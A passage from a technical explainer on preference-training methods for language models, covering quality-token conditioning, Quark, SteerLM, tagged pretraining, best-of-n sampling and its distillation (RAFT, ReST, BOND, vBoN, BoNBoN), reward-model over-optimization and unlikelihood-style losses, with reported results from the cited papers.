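| Fraction of responses in the top bin | Win rate over the original model | KL divergence (nats) | Top-bin examples among 10,000 samples |
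|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 75% | 0.69 | 5,000 |
| 1/5 | 90% | 1.61 | 2,000 |
| 1/10 | 95% | 2.30 | 1,000 |
| 1/100 | 99.5% | 4.61 | 100 |

Even with two bins, the win rate is 75%, above the two-thirds ceiling for pairwise tokens. The difference is larger in the running example, where a reward model that scores G above B puts every G in the top half, so the top token gives G 100% of the probability. The gain comes from the reward model, which averages over many noisy comparisons before any response receives a token. But training a reward model gives up part of the simplicity that made the method attractive.

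The last column shows the drawback. The ideal win rates are the same as for filtering with the same fraction, and both methods have only q of the data as direct examples of the top bin. The advantage of conditional training is that the other responses still train the shared weights. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022) compared the two approaches in theory in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* They concluded that conditioning should do better if poor examples still carry useful information about the task, though the model also has to learn a more complicated function that covers every possible reward.

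Chen and colleagues had already tested whether the Decision Transformer did more than imitate the best part of its data. They trained imitators on the top 10%, 25% and 40% of the data. On most tasks the Decision Transformer was about as good as the best of these imitators, which suggests that it had mostly learned to pick out the good examples. This is convenient because nobody has to find the right percentage by trial and error, but it is a smaller achievement than improving on the best examples.

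### Rare scores, ignored tokens and lucky outcomes

Fine-grained scores tempt people to request a higher reward than any in the data, but the model has no examples of what should follow such a request. *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found that performance followed the requested reward up to roughly the highest value in the dataset and then dropped sharply. Requesting a reward that is rare in the data also causes problems. In Brandfonbrener and colleagues' analysis, the bound on the error from finite data is proportional to 1/α, where α is the chance of seeing the requested reward in the data.

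That chance can shrink very quickly in long tasks. Brandfonbrener and colleagues constructed a simple task of H steps in which the only rewards worth requesting occur in at most one run in 10^(H/2), or one in ten billion at 20 steps. Methods that learn the value of individual steps don't need a whole successful run in their data, because they can join the good first half of one attempt to the good second half of another. Conditioning on a score for the whole sequence cannot generally do this.

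A model can also ignore the token, because it learns to use the token only as far as doing so helps predict the text, and a token based on pairwise labels helps very little. In the running example, a model that uses the token perfectly lowers its average loss by 0.027 nats per response. With noiseless labels and no ties, the reduction is 0.19 nats, or less than 0.001 nats per token over a 200-token response. A small error in modelling grammar or vocabulary could raise the loss by more than that, so the training signal for using the token is weak.

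The preceding text can also weaken the token's effect. *Steerable by Design* (Castillo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model trained on a mixture of Wikipedia and Reddit. Without a label, the model must infer the source from the text so far, and a few Reddit-style sentences can shift everything that follows. A label identifies the source, but if the preceding text already reveals most of that information, the label adds little to the model's predictions, and training does little to make the model depend on it. A user's prompt can then pull the model away from the requested behaviour.

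Fine-tuning makes this harder because the tokens are new to the model. When Korbak and colleagues introduced them into models already pretrained in the ordinary way, both the misalignment score and general ability got notably worse for the first 100 million tokens of training. A dataset of 10,000 preference pairs with 200-token responses contains only four million response tokens. The models and tasks differ, so the 100 million figure doesn't transfer directly, but a new token may need more training data than a preference dataset contains.

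Luck is the most basic of the three problems because more data doesn't fix it. Brandfonbrener and colleagues describe a choice between two actions that are equally common in the data. For example, say the safe action always earns 0.9, while the gamble earns 1 with a probability of 10% and otherwise nothing. If we ask for a reward of 1, the model always gambles, because the safe action never earned exactly 1. Its average reward is then 0.1, although 0.9 was available. The model learned which action people had taken when the reward was 1, but the developer wanted to know which action would lead to a high reward.

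One could ask for 0.9 here, but that doesn't always work. In another of their examples, the only possible rewards are 0 and 1. Suppose a good action succeeds 90% of the time but makes up only 10% of the data, while a bad action succeeds 10% of the time and makes up the other 90%. Both actions then produce the same number of successes in the data, so a model asked for success picks each half the time. It succeeds in 50% of attempts, when always picking the good action would succeed in 90%.

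When a fixed reward model scores a single answer, chance doesn't affect the result, because the same text always gets the same score. Chance does affect raw human labels, where a poor answer can get the good token because the labeller was careless or because it was compared with a worse one. It also affects long conversations and tasks with tools, where the outcome depends partly on what other people and programs do. PPO handles chance better because it works with average rewards, so an action that succeeds one time in ten is rewarded for the one success and penalized for the nine failures.

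### Quark, Chain of Hindsight and SteerLM

Several groups tried to fix these weaknesses while keeping the supervised loss. *Quark* (Lu, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) dealt with rare scores by producing new data. The model writes responses, a reward function scores them, and the program sorts all the responses so far by score, usually into five bins of equal size. The model then trains on all the bins, each marked with its own token, under a KL penalty that keeps it near the original model. It writes new responses after the top bin's token, these join the pool, and the process repeats. As the pool improves, the top token comes to stand for better text.

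Lu and colleagues tested Quark on GPT-2 with prompts that tend to provoke toxic continuations. They drew 25 continuations for each prompt and estimated the probability that at least one was toxic:

| Model | Probability of at least one toxic continuation in 25 | Perplexity of the output (lower is more fluent) |
|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-2 | 52.0% | 11.3 |
| PPO | 4.4% | 14.3 |
| Quark | 3.5% | 12.5 |

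Quark did slightly better than PPO on both measures, with fewer parameters and less training time. On these prompts, human judges called each model's text less toxic than the other's in 12% of comparisons and saw no difference in the rest. But they found Quark's text more fluent in 28% of comparisons, and PPO's in 18%.

When Lu and colleagues drew all of Quark's new samples from the original model, the probability of a toxic continuation was 18.3%, compared with 3.5% for the full method on the same validation prompts. Most of Quark's advantage therefore depends on fresh samples from the improving model, which PPO also uses. Training on the top bin alone cut the probability to 1.4%, but perplexity rose from 12.7 to 21.9 and the share of distinct word pairs fell from 0.79 to 0.43. The poorer samples therefore kept the model fluent and varied, which directly supports the original argument for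 the method.

Quark loses much of the original simplicity, however. It needs a reward function and a frozen copy of the model, and it has to generate text throughout training, which was the slow part of PPO. The only part of PPO it removes is the value model. Quark also sorts responses to all prompts together. If one prompt is easy and another hard, most responses to the easy prompt land in the top bin whatever their relative quality, so the token reflects the prompt more than the response. This is a bigger problem for helpfulness than for toxicity, which can be judged by a fairly uniform standard across prompts. It may partly explain why neither Quark nor a plain binary token beat the SFT model on general instructions in AlpacaFarm.

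Chain of Hindsight, a 2023 method by Liu, Sferrazza and Abbeel, replaced the bare token with words. Each training example contains both responses to a prompt, each introduced by a phrase such as "a good answer is" or "a bad answer is". The model has already learned what these words mean, so it doesn't have to learn a new token from scratch, and it can compare the two responses within one text. In human evaluations of summaries and dialogue, people preferred its output to that of SFT and RLHF baselines. But the training target isn't necessarily better. If the good answer comes first in the training text, its distribution is that of chosen responses, which gives G the same 61.6% as before. The comparison can affect only an answer that follows another answer, and at generation time there is no earlier one.

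SteerLM, which NVIDIA published later the same year, replaced the single score with several. A separate model rates each response for attributes such as quality, helpfulness, humour and toxicity. The language model then trains on responses with their ratings in the prompt, so users can choose the ratings they want. In a further round, the language model generates responses to prompts that specify high ratings, the rating model scores them, and the language model trains on them with their new ratings. Human and automatic judges preferred SteerLM's responses to those of several models trained with RLHF. This shows that the recipe can produce a good assistant, but it doesn't isolate the effect of conditioning, because the systems also differed in their training data and starting models.

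Using several attributes also makes it easy for a user to ask for a combination that the model has hardly seen. If each of five independent attributes has its top rating on a tenth of responses, only one response in 100,000 has all five. Real attributes overlap, so the true share would be higher.

### Tagged pretraining since 2025

More recent work has mostly returned to pretraining, where there is enough text to teach a model what a tag means. Korbak and colleagues noted that Google's PaLM 2 team got good results on toxicity by adding control tokens to only a fraction of the data. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) labels documents with information about their source, and places this method in the same line of work as CTRL and Korbak and colleagues. According to Castillo and colleagues, the method made pretraining more efficient and let users reduce harmful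 output by choosing the label.

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, tagged harmful text while training models with 1.7 billion parameters, nearly 14 times the size of Korbak and colleagues'. They inserted a warning token at 5% of positions in unsafe passages and never in safe text. During generation, their program keeps several possible continuations, checks how likely the model is to produce the warning token after each one, and discards the half where that token is most likely, instead of asking the model for good text. This uses the model as its own classifier, drawing on information that ordinary conditional generation doesn't use.

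The main test was how often the model complied with harmful requests after some further, harmless fine-tuning on school mathematics:

| Pretraining | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
| Harmful text rewritten, with added refusals and moral education, no tags | 20.0% |
| Full method, with tags | 8.4% |

The second row supports the argument against filtering, since a model trained without harmful text was worse at handling requests for it. Rewriting the data accounts for more than half of the total improvement, and the tags seem to account for most of the rest. Maini and colleagues also tried adding tags only during instruction tuning, after standard pretraining, and about 30% of harmful requests succeeded. They conclude that tags must come early. Korbak and colleagues' result on personal data points in the same direction,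 but the gap between 30% and 8% probably overstates the effect of timing, because the model with late tags was also trained without the rewritten data.

Castillo and colleagues tried to stop the model from ignoring the token. They replaced the two tokens with 844 features, each describing something about the upcoming text, and fed them to the model through a separate channel that the text cannot alter. They also spliced together pieces of different documents, which made the preceding text less useful for predicting what came next and the features more useful. When they searched for prompts that would undo the requested behaviour, their three-billion-parameter model kept 92% of its steering strength. A similar-sized model that they fine-tuned to follow a SteerLM-style list of the same features in its prompt kept 73%. The separate channel also did better in a smaller experiment, with about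 400 million parameters and the same data for both designs.

The three-billion-parameter model did modestly worse than the comparison model on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, scoring 35.0% against 38.6%. Castillo and colleagues attribute this to having repeated their training text nearly ten times. They repeated it because labelling enough fresh text for a single pass would have taken about half as much computation as the pretraining itself. Other researchers have also intervened during pretraining, but without the tokens. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) credits Korbak and colleagues with an early success in bringing safety into pretraining, but its own method uses an online version of DPO to compare samples during pretraining.

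## Why is best-of-n sampling hard to train into a model?

Best-of-n sampling improves a model's answers without changing the model. The reference model writes n responses to a prompt, a reward model scores them, and the program returns the one with the highest score. The method has only one setting, n, and no training run that could fail. But each answer requires n generations and n scorings, so developers would like a model whose first attempt is as good as the best of n. The obvious way to get one is to fine-tune on the winning responses, which improves the model but usually leaves it well short of best-of-n sampling.

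### What the best of n samples looks like

Let q(x, y) be y's rank, the share of the reference model's responses to prompt x that score no higher than y. All n samples score no higher than y with probability qⁿ. If no two responses have the same score, it follows that

P(best-of-n returns y) = q(x, y)ⁿ − (q(x, y) − reference(y | x))ⁿ

Because any particular long response has a tiny probability, the formula is very close to n × reference(y | x) × q(x, y)ⁿ⁻¹. At n = 2, this is the target of preferred-only fine-tuning with a perfect labeller, which can at most double a response's probability. With a larger n, the probability can increase by up to a factor of n.

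Best-of-n sampling beats a single response from the reference model with probability n/(n + 1), as judged by the reward model that does the selecting. All n + 1 responses come from the reference model, so each is equally likely to score highest, and best-of-n chooses from n of them.

For the distance from the reference model, researchers long used the formula

KL divergence = log n − (n − 1)/n

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that this is only an upper bound. It is accurate when the model is unlikely to repeat a response in n attempts, but it can be far too high when only a few answers are likely, as with a question about the capital of France. They also proved that the win rate is at most n/(n + 1), since repeated responses lead to ties.

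| n | Win rate over the reference model (upper bound) | KL divergence in nats (upper bound) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 66.7% | 0.19 |
| 4 | 80.0% | 0.64 |
| 16 | 94.1% | 1.84 |
| 64 | 98.5% | 3.17 |
| 1,024 | 99.9% | 5.93 |
| 60,000 | 99.998% | 10.00 |

The running example is almost the same as the one Beirami and colleagues used to refute the old formula. If the reward model always scores G above B, best-of-n returns B only when all n samples are B. G's probability is therefore 1 − 1/2ⁿ, which is 75% at n = 2 and 94% at n = 4. The KL divergence at n = 4 is 0.46 nats, while the old formula gives 0.64. For any n, the divergence stays at or below log 2, or 0.69 nats. A developer using PPO would need β ≈ 0.37 to also give G a 94% probability.

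Best-of-n sampling achieves nearly the highest win rate that any distribution can reach at a given KL divergence from the original model. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024) calculated this maximum in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*. Best-of-n comes within one percentage point of it at every n, with the largest gap at n = 2. Sampling until a response lands in the top tenth gives a 95% win rate at 2.30 nats, while best-of-19 reaches the same win rate at 2.00 nats. However, the threshold method needs only ten samples on average, and Beirami and colleagues conclude that it raises the reward more for a given amount of computation.

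However, best-of-n sampling needs many samples to move far from the reference model, because once n is large, doubling it adds only about 0.7 nats of KL divergence. Reaching 10 nats would take about 60,000 samples for every answer, while a model trained with PPO can move that far and still answer with a single sample.

### When a larger n makes answers worse

The 99.9% win rate is calculated from the reward model's scores, some of which are too high. Choosing the highest of n scores favours the overrated responses. Suppose each score is the response's true quality plus an independent random error, both normally distributed with the same spread. Then a response that scores three points above average is, on average, only 1.5 points better than average. As n grows, the winner's score overstates its quality by more.

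In this simple model, true quality still rises with n, but more slowly than the score. Real reward models make worse errors. They give some unusual responses very high scores for no good reason, and a search through thousands of samples is likely to find one. Beyond some point, the answers get worse while their scores keep rising, which researchers call over-optimization.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect at OpenAI. Human labels would have cost too much, so they let a reward model with six billion parameters stand in for the human judges and called it the gold model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. They then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels, and used the smaller models to guide best-of-n sampling or PPO. The gold model's score at first rose and later fell.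 With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, these curves fitted the gold score:

best-of-n: d × (s − c × d)

PPO: d × (s − c × log d)

Here s and c are constants that depend on the reward model and the method. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

The first formula implies that the gold score peaks at d = s/2c and returns to its starting value at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. For example, if the score peaks at 2 nats (n ≈ 19), the gain is gone by 8 nats (n ≈ 8,100). For PPO, the gain disappears at about 7.4 times the peak's KL divergence.

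Training the reward model on more comparisons led to higher gold scores and less over-optimization, while reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Adding a KL penalty to PPO did not measurably improve the gold score at a given KL distance from the initial policy. The penalty had the same effect as stopping early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

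Best-of-n sampling stays much closer to the reference model than PPO does for the same improvement, but the experiment doesn't show that this makes it safer. When Gao and colleagues compared the two methods at equal scores from the smaller reward model, the results looked similar, and PPO reached the higher peak in gold score. Overoptimization also occurs with direct preference losses. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the PPO formula fits them too, with win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the gold score.

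Over-optimization therefore limits what is worth distilling. A model that perfectly imitated best-of-60,000 sampling would also reproduce the reward model's worst mistakes.

### Sample, select, fine-tune, repeat

The simplest form of best-of-n distillation is a loop:

1. Draw n responses from the current model for each prompt in a batch.
2. Score them with the reward model and keep the best one for each prompt.
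3. Run SFT on the winners.
4. Return to step 1 with the improved model.

The idea came from expert iteration, which Anthony, Tian and Barber introduced in 2017 for the board game Hex. A tree search found strong moves, a neural network learned to predict them, and the improved network guided the next search. Their final program beat MoHex 1.0, a former champion among Hex programs. With language models, best-of-n sampling replaces the tree search.

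RAFT, short for reward-ranked fine-tuning, is a direct application of the loop. Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *RAFT*, started from the seven-billion-parameter LLaMA and trained it on the chosen responses in Anthropic's dialogue dataset, which is preferred-only fine-tuning. They then ran RAFT with 2,048 prompts per round and up to 32 samples per prompt, and compared it with PPO:

| Model or text | Average reward on new prompts | Perplexity (lower is better) |
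|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | −0.435 | 4.78 |
| Preferred-only fine-tuning | 0.772 | 3.78 |
| Chosen responses in the dataset | 1.873 | – |
| PPO | 2.077 | 4.16 |
| RAFT, 32 samples per prompt | 2.294 | 4.03 |

The model trained only on chosen responses scored far below those responses, while RAFT scored above them. Training a model on its own highest-scoring samples can therefore make it score higher than the data it started from. In 100 comparisons with the PPO model, human judges preferred RAFT 66 times and PPO 14 times, with 20 ties. RAFT also needed only one model in memory at a time and finished in about 7 hours, compared with 8.7 hours for the fastest PPO run.

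This comparison somewhat favors RAFT. Full PPO training didn't fit into memory, so Dong and colleagues used PPO to train only LoRA's add-on weights, while RAFT updated the whole model. A PPO run with a weaker KL penalty also reached a reward of 2.16, but with higher perplexity, and human judges preferred RAFT to it by only 44 to 32. The experiment shows that RAFT's loop can compete with a constrained version of PPO on a small budget.

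ReST, which Google researchers introduced the same year, needs less sampling because it reuses responses. Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling*, split the loop into two kinds of step. In a Grow step, the model writes a large set of responses. Several Improve steps then train the model on the responses in this set that score above a reward threshold, which rises with each step. Gulcehre and colleagues tested ReST on machine translation, and according to *Exploring Advanced Large Language Models with LLMsuite* (2024), it significantly improved translations on two standard benchmarks, IWSLT 2014 and WMT 2020, as measured by automatic scores and human judges.

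Meta used the loop on a much larger scale in *Llama 2* (2023), under the name rejection sampling. Only the 70-billion-parameter version generated samples, and the smaller versions trained on the best of them. The early rounds of preference training used rejection sampling alone, and Meta added PPO only at the end. Meta's own reward models scored the chat model above ChatGPT in both helpfulness and safety after the third round. Meta's researchers acknowledged that those reward models might favour a model trained to score well on them, and the margins were smaller when GPT-4 was the judge. Human judges compared the final 70-billion-parameter model with ChatGPT and preferred it in 36% of cases, with 31.5% ties. Rejection sampling thus made up much of the preference training of a leading open model, but these results don't show how much PPO added.

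Meta kept the selection step for Llama 3. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes sampling 10 to 30 responses per prompt from the best available chat model and using the ones the reward model scored highest as SFT data.

### Where the gain gets lost

Dong and colleagues' RAFT model also fell well short of best-of-n sampling. Its average reward was 2.294, compared with 3.43 for best-of-32 sampling from the starting model. Increasing the number of samples per prompt from 8 to 32 raised the reward of the best responses from the starting model by 0.95, but raised the trained model's reward by only 0.15. In AlpacaFarm too, expert iteration performed well below the best-of-n sampling it was meant to copy.

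Part of the problem is wasted data. With 2,048 prompts and 32 samples each, every round of RAFT generates 65,536 responses and trains on only the best one for each prompt, about 3% of the total. The reward model ranks all 32 responses to a prompt, but the loss leaves out the other 31, so a close second has no more effect on training than the worst response. The loss also leaves out the margin, so a prompt whose best response was only slightly better than the rest has the same weight as one whose best response was far better.

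The winners also carry a weak signal, as quality tokens do. SFT on them can reduce the loss by no more than the KL divergence between the best-of-n distribution and the reference model. At n = 32 this is at most 2.5 nats per response, or about 0.012 nats per token over 200 tokens. An answer may have won because it corrected a false assumption in the question, but SFT also raises the probability of its opening phrase, its examples and its punctuation.

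With unlimited data the accidental features would cancel out, because they would be no more common among the winners than among the other samples, but a few thousand winners and several passes over them leave the model moving away from the reference model in directions unrelated to quality. Two groups found signs of this. Gui and colleagues trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters on the best of 8 samples, and it improved only marginally on the reference model. Amini, Vieira and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Best-of-N Alignment*, tried SFT on winners from as many as 600 samples per prompt, and their models drifted too far from the reference model for the reward they gained.

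Even with unlimited data, one round at n = 32 can make a good response at most 32 times as likely. Increasing n helps less and less. Dong and colleagues show that if the reward is bounded, the expected gain of the best of n samples over the average is at most a constant times √log n. Repeating the loop is more efficient in theory, because the best of n responses, each itself the best of n, is the best of n² original samples. Two perfect rounds at n = 32 would therefore equal best-of-1,024 sampling.

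RAFT ran for 10 to 12 rounds at this setting before its reward levelled off, and it still hadn't reached the target of its first round. Each round covered only 2,048 prompts, and the test used different ones. Best-of-n sampling checks several answers to the question being asked, so it can discard one that contains a mistake. A fine-tuned model has to avoid the mistake at the first attempt, using general habits it picked up from the winning answers to other prompts. *Beyond Human Data* (2023), which applied a version of ReST to mathematics and programming, mentions a similar limit. Self-training greatly improved the share of problems solved at the first attempt, but that share may not quite reach the share solved at least once in many attempts.

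Selection can also help less in later rounds. If training makes a model's responses more alike, the best of n is barely better than the average. Meta's researchers found that the best sampling temperature, the setting that controls how varied the samples are, changed during training, so they had to readjust it between rounds. For the preference-trained Llama 2 model, it was between 1.2 and 1.3 when drawing 10 to 100 samples, above the usual value of 1.

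### Matching the whole distribution

In the summer of 2024, three groups tried to recover more of the lost gain. All of them started from the formula for the best-of-n distribution, which is close to

n × reference(y | x) × exp((n − 1) × log q(x, y))

Apart from the constant, this has the same form as the optimum of the KL-penalized objective, with log q as the reward and 1/(n − 1) as β. A developer can therefore use reinforcement learning to train a model toward best-of-n by replacing each raw reward with the logarithm of the response's rank.

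The replacement has two useful effects. Only the order of the scores matters, so a response with an extremely high score counts for no more than any other top-ranked response. The logarithm also makes improving a bad answer count for more than improving a good one. Moving from the bottom 1% to the median raises log q by 3.9, while moving from the median to the top raises it by only 0.7. Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024), in *BOND*, suspect that both effects make over-optimization less likely. But the ranks still come from the reward model, so a response that it wrongly ranks at the top stays there.

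The choice of divergence matters too. SFT on winners minimizes the forward KL divergence, KL(best-of-n ‖ trained model), which averages over the winners. It is large when the model gives little probability to responses that often win, but it rises only slightly when the model still gives bad answers. The backward KL divergence, KL(trained model ‖ best-of-n), averages over the model's own responses, so it is large when the model often gives answers that rarely win. Suppose n is 10 in the running example, so the target gives B a probability of 0.1%, but the trained model still answers B 10% of the time. The forward divergence is then 0.10 nats and the backward divergence is 0.37 nats.

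**BOND**, from Google DeepMind, minimizes a weighted sum of the forward and backward divergences, called the Jeffreys divergence. The forward part is SFT on the best of n samples. The backward part is a policy gradient, in which the program samples responses from the current model and raises or lowers each one's probability according to its reward. To estimate a response's rank, the program draws other responses to the same prompt and counts how many score no higher. Sessa and colleagues used 16 of these in their first experiments, which trained a T5 model to summarize news articles. With equal weights, training reduced both divergences, and the trained model's responses ranked about as highly as with the backward part alone and higher than with the forward part alone.

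Drawing 16 extra samples per prompt is expensive, so the practical version, J-BOND, makes do with two. It also never aims directly at a large n. A slowly changing copy of the model, called the anchor, provides the samples, and the model learns to imitate the best of two responses from the anchor. At each step:

1. The current model writes one response to each prompt, and the anchor writes two.
2. SFT raises the probability of the better anchor response.
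3. The current model's response gets a reward of −log 16, or −2.77, if it scores below both anchor responses, and 0 otherwise. The policy gradient uses this reward together with a KL penalty towards the anchor.
4. The anchor's weights move a small part of the way, such as 2%, towards those of the current model.

The value −2.77 makes the crude estimate correct for a response of median quality. Such a response scores below both anchor responses a quarter of the time, so its expected reward is −2.77/4 = −0.69, the logarithm of its rank, 1/2. The anchor keeps improving, so the target does too, and the developer doesn't need to choose n in advance.

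Sessa and colleagues compared J-BOND with REINFORCE, a policy-gradient algorithm simpler than PPO, on Google's seven-billion-parameter Gemma model. They chose REINFORCE because earlier work had found that it outperformed PPO. J-BOND reached a higher reward at the same KL divergence than REINFORCE did with any of four values of β. The comparison used reward-model scores, so it doesn't show that people would prefer J-BOND's answers. But Google also used J-BOND for models it released, including Gemma 1.1 and CodeGemma 1.1.

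**Variational best-of-n** (vBoN), from ETH Zürich, uses PPO to minimize only the backward KL divergence. Amini and colleagues prepare for estimating ranks before training. The reference model generates M responses to each prompt, and the reward model scores them. During training, a new response's estimated rank is the share of these stored scores that it beats. They used M = 200 for summarization. On 5,000 prompts, estimates from 250 samples were statistically indistinguishable from estimates from 600, and even 32 samples gave competitive results after ten minutes of preparation on one processor. Because n is a setting in the loss, raising it from 10 to 500 requires no further samples.

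Amini and colleagues compared vBoN with PPO on the ordinary reward, and also with DPO and BoNBoN. In the first test, a version of GPT-2 wrote film reviews and a classifier rewarded positive ones. They ran each method 32 or 33 times with different settings and looked for the Pareto front, the runs that no other fine-tuning run beat on both quality and closeness to the reference model:

| Method | Share of the front for win rate and KL | Share of the front for average reward and KL |
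|---|---|---|
| vBoN | 50% | 50% |
| DPO | 42% | 10% |
| PPO | 4% | 33% |
| BoNBoN | 4% | 7% |

These shares don't show how far apart the methods were, because a run just behind the front counts the same as one far behind it. The second test was summarization with a 2.8-billion-parameter model. A separate, larger reward model judged the summaries, which guards against some over-optimization. vBoN did significantly better than PPO at low sampling temperatures and about as well at high ones. Best-of-n sampling itself beat every trained model in both tests.

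**BoNBoN**, by Gui and colleagues, is the closest of the three to ordinary supervised training. It samples n responses per prompt from the reference model once, before training, and keeps both the best and the worst. The loss has two parts. One is SFT on the best response. The other looks at how much more probable the best response is than the worst under the trained model, compares this with the same quantity under the reference model, and pushes the difference towards a fixed number:

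loss = α × (−log model(best | x)) + (1 − α) × (Δ − Tₙ)²

Δ = log [model(best | x) / model(worst | x)] − log [reference(best | x) / reference(worst | x)]

Tₙ = (n − 1) × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n − 1))

Gui and colleagues proved that Tₙ is the average value of Δ for a model with exactly the best-of-n distribution. At n = 8, Tₙ is 18.15 nats. The method therefore doesn't have to estimate any response's rank, and the theory fixes the strength of the contrast, which DPO users have to find by trial and error. The SFT part stops the model from meeting the target by making both responses less likely.

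With n = 8, BoNBoN did much better than SFT on the same winners. It also balanced win rate and KL divergence better than DPO and IPO, a related loss that uses a squared error. To reach a similar win rate, DPO and IPO models changed much more, in some cases nearly doubling the length of their answers. Gui and colleagues didn't compare BoNBoN with PPO. The reward model that ranked their training data also judged the results, so their experiment measures how well a model imitates best-of-n sampling but can't detect over-optimization. Amini and colleagues got less favourable results for BoNBoN, which suggests that its advantage depends on the task.

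| Algorithm | What training minimizes | How it finds a response's rank | Result against reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| BOND | forward and backward KL | compares it with fresh samples, only two in J-BOND | higher reward than REINFORCE at equal KL |
| vBoN | backward KL, using PPO | compares it with stored scores, such as 200 per prompt | 50% of the win-rate front, against 4% for PPO |
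| BoNBoN | SFT loss on the best of n, plus a squared contrast with the worst | uses only the best and worst, with a target from theory | 4% of the win-rate front in Amini and colleagues' test, the same as PPO |

All three algorithms have a way to make poor responses less likely, which SFT on winners lacks. BOND and vBoN do this by scoring the current model's own samples, and BoNBoN does it by using the worst of the n responses. This makes them more complex than SFT. J-BOND has no value model, but it generates text throughout training and keeps an anchor and a reward model alongside the model it trains. vBoN needs everything that PPO needs, plus the stored scores. Only BoNBoN still trains on a fixed dataset, and its second term is a direct preference loss.

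Later work has used the same ranks for a different purpose. In the 2025 version of their paper, Beirami and colleagues cite inference-aware alignment, a method by Balashankar and colleagues for developers who will keep using best-of-n sampling after training. It adjusts the rank-based reward to make the best of several samples as good as possible, instead of trying to get the whole benefit from a single sample.

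## What happened when losses also pushed down rejected outputs?

SFT on selected responses never directly lowers the probability of a bad one. The obvious remedy is to add a loss term that does, and researchers had such a term years before preference training became common. When Rafailov and colleagues tried a simple version of it on preference pairs, the model wrote nonsense. Two ranking losses from spring 2023, RRHF and SLiC-HF, avoided this because they stopped pushing down the rejected output once the pair was in the right order.

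### Unlikelihood training as a cure for repetition

In *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019) addressed a different problem, which is that language models tend to repeat themselves, especially under greedy decoding, where the program always picks the most probable next token. When their model continued Wikipedia articles this way, 44.2% of its four-word sequences were repeats, compared with 0.6% in human text.

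Unlikelihood training adds a penalty for unwanted tokens at each position:

loss = −log model(correct token) − α × Σ log(1 − model(c)), summed over the unwanted tokens c

The unwanted tokens are those that have already appeared in the text, except the correct next token. In a second stage, the model writes its own continuations and the loss penalizes tokens in repeated phrases. With both stages, repeats fell to 5.8%, while perplexity rose only from 25.6 to 26.7. Crowdworkers found the new model's continuations more natural than the ordinary model's in 82% of comparisons.

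The exact form of the penalty matters. A network gives every token a raw score, then converts the scores into probabilities. If an unwanted token has probability p, minimizing −log(1 − p) lowers its raw score in proportion to p. The push fades as the token becomes rare, from 0.5 when p is 50% to 0.01 when p is 1%. At the same position, the first term raises the correct token, so probability taken from the unwanted token can move to the correct one.

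### How the naive version breaks

Rafailov and colleagues included a baseline called unlikelihood in the DPO paper, but with a different formula:

loss = −log model(chosen | x) + α × log model(rejected | x)

Here α lies between 0 and 1, and the second term uses log p instead of the original penalty, −log(1 − p). The original penalty would have had almost no effect on whole responses, because any long response has a tiny probability, which makes −log(1 − p) close to zero. It can still work on individual tokens, which is how Korbak and colleagues used it in pretraining. With log p, however, the push on a token's raw score is 1 − p, so it gets stronger as the token becomes rarer, from 0.5 at a probability of 50% to 0.99 at 1%.

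In theory, a small negative term should help. Suppose again that both responses in each pair come from the reference model, and that a is a response's average chance of winning. Averaged over all pairs, the loss gives the log-probability of response y a weight of

2 × reference(y | x) × [a − α × (1 − a)]

If all these weights are positive, the target distribution is proportional to them. In the running example with α = 0.5, G gets a probability of 84.7%, compared with 61.6% from preferred-only fine-tuning. But B's weight becomes negative once α exceeds 0.62. The loss then has no minimum, because making B less likely always lowers it further. A response that wins only a tenth of its comparisons gets a negative weight once α exceeds 0.11.

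The problem is worse in real datasets, because a long response usually appears only once. A rejected response then never appears as a chosen one, and the loss has no minimum for any α above zero. For example, if a chosen and a rejected response each have 200 tokens with a typical probability of 30%, each response has a log-probability of about −241. Raising the chosen response's probability can lower the loss by at most 241 nats, but lowering the rejected response's probability can reduce it without limit. Training also keeps pushing the rejected response down long after the chosen one has become more likely.

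Most tokens in a rejected response are ordinary words. When training lowers their probability, the loss doesn't determine which other tokens gain it, so that probability can shift to tokens that appear in neither response and make no sense in context.

The loss was adapted from a method designed to prevent repetition, but the appendix of the DPO paper shows that it caused extreme repetition in summaries of Reddit posts. For a post about a woman who hadn't answered the writer's texts, the model's summary was the word "girl" followed by "when" over and over. Another summary started to describe an old woman tripping, then became a string of "when". Rafailov and colleagues sampled these at a temperature of 1, so the repetition came from the model's own probabilities and not from greedy decoding.

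Rafailov and colleagues blamed the unconstrained lowering of likelihood. They left the baseline out of their summarization and dialogue tests but kept it in a simpler test on film reviews. That test used all six pairs from four completions of each prompt, so the two middle-ranked completions each appeared as both chosen and rejected, which may have limited the damage. DPO gives less weight to pairs that the model already orders correctly.

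### RRHF stops when the order is right

Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *RRHF*, used a loss that compares several responses to the same prompt. The model's score for a response is its average log-probability per token:

score(y) = log model(y | x) / number of tokens in y

loss = Σ max(0, score(worse) − score(better)) − log model(best | x)

The sum covers every pair of responses with different rewards. Each term is zero once the better response has the higher score, so making the worse response even less likely doesn't lower the loss further. Dividing by length matters because longer responses usually have lower total log-probabilities, whatever their quality. The last term is SFT on the best response, which stops the model from getting the order right by making every response improbable.

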